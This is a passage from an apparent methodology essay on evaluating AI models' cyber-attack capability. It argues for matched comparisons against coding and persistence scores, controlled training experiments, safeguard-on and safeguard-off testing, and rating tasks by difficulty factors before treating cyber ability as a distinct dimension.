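A gain on long security tasks could come from better persistence or from a change specific to security, and comparing it with the gain on long software tasks would help distinguish the two. If software tasks improved as much, better persistence would explain the gain, and the evaluator would not need to posit a new ability. If they hardly improved, something specific to security probably changed. Without this comparison, the Mythos Preview results are not enough to decide between these explanations.

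Testing a network of expected relations would require training experiments. The category would gain support if extra practice on security problems improved long attacks but not equally long software projects, and lose support if practice on ordinary long projects improved long attacks just as much. Developers are best placed to run such experiments, but they would need strict controls because the training might make a model more dangerous.

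The evaluator would then test whether a cyber score predicts success on unfamiliar practice networks better than a general index, a coding score and a time horizon together. As a control, she should measure how much another coding test improves the same predictions. She should also compare models with and without their safeguards, because otherwise a model that refuses to attack will look like one that can't. If she can test some developers' models only with safeguards on, she shouldn't rank those models against the others.

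The largest gap is in understanding what makes these tasks hard. Voudouris and colleagues hypothesise that difficulty may depend on the length of the attack, the novelty of the weakness and the specialist knowledge required. An evaluator could rate practice tasks on each of these factors before testing, then vary one while holding the others constant. Until someone does this for several models, a single cyber score could combine quite different strengths, and nobody could predict with much confidence how a model would perform against a kind of defence it had not faced.

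The evidence so far is enough to treat cyber ability as a provisional category with its own tests, but not to define a unit for it or claim that it is a separate dimension. If the matched comparisons showed that coding skill and persistence predict the results just as well, evaluators could stop treating cyber ability as distinct.
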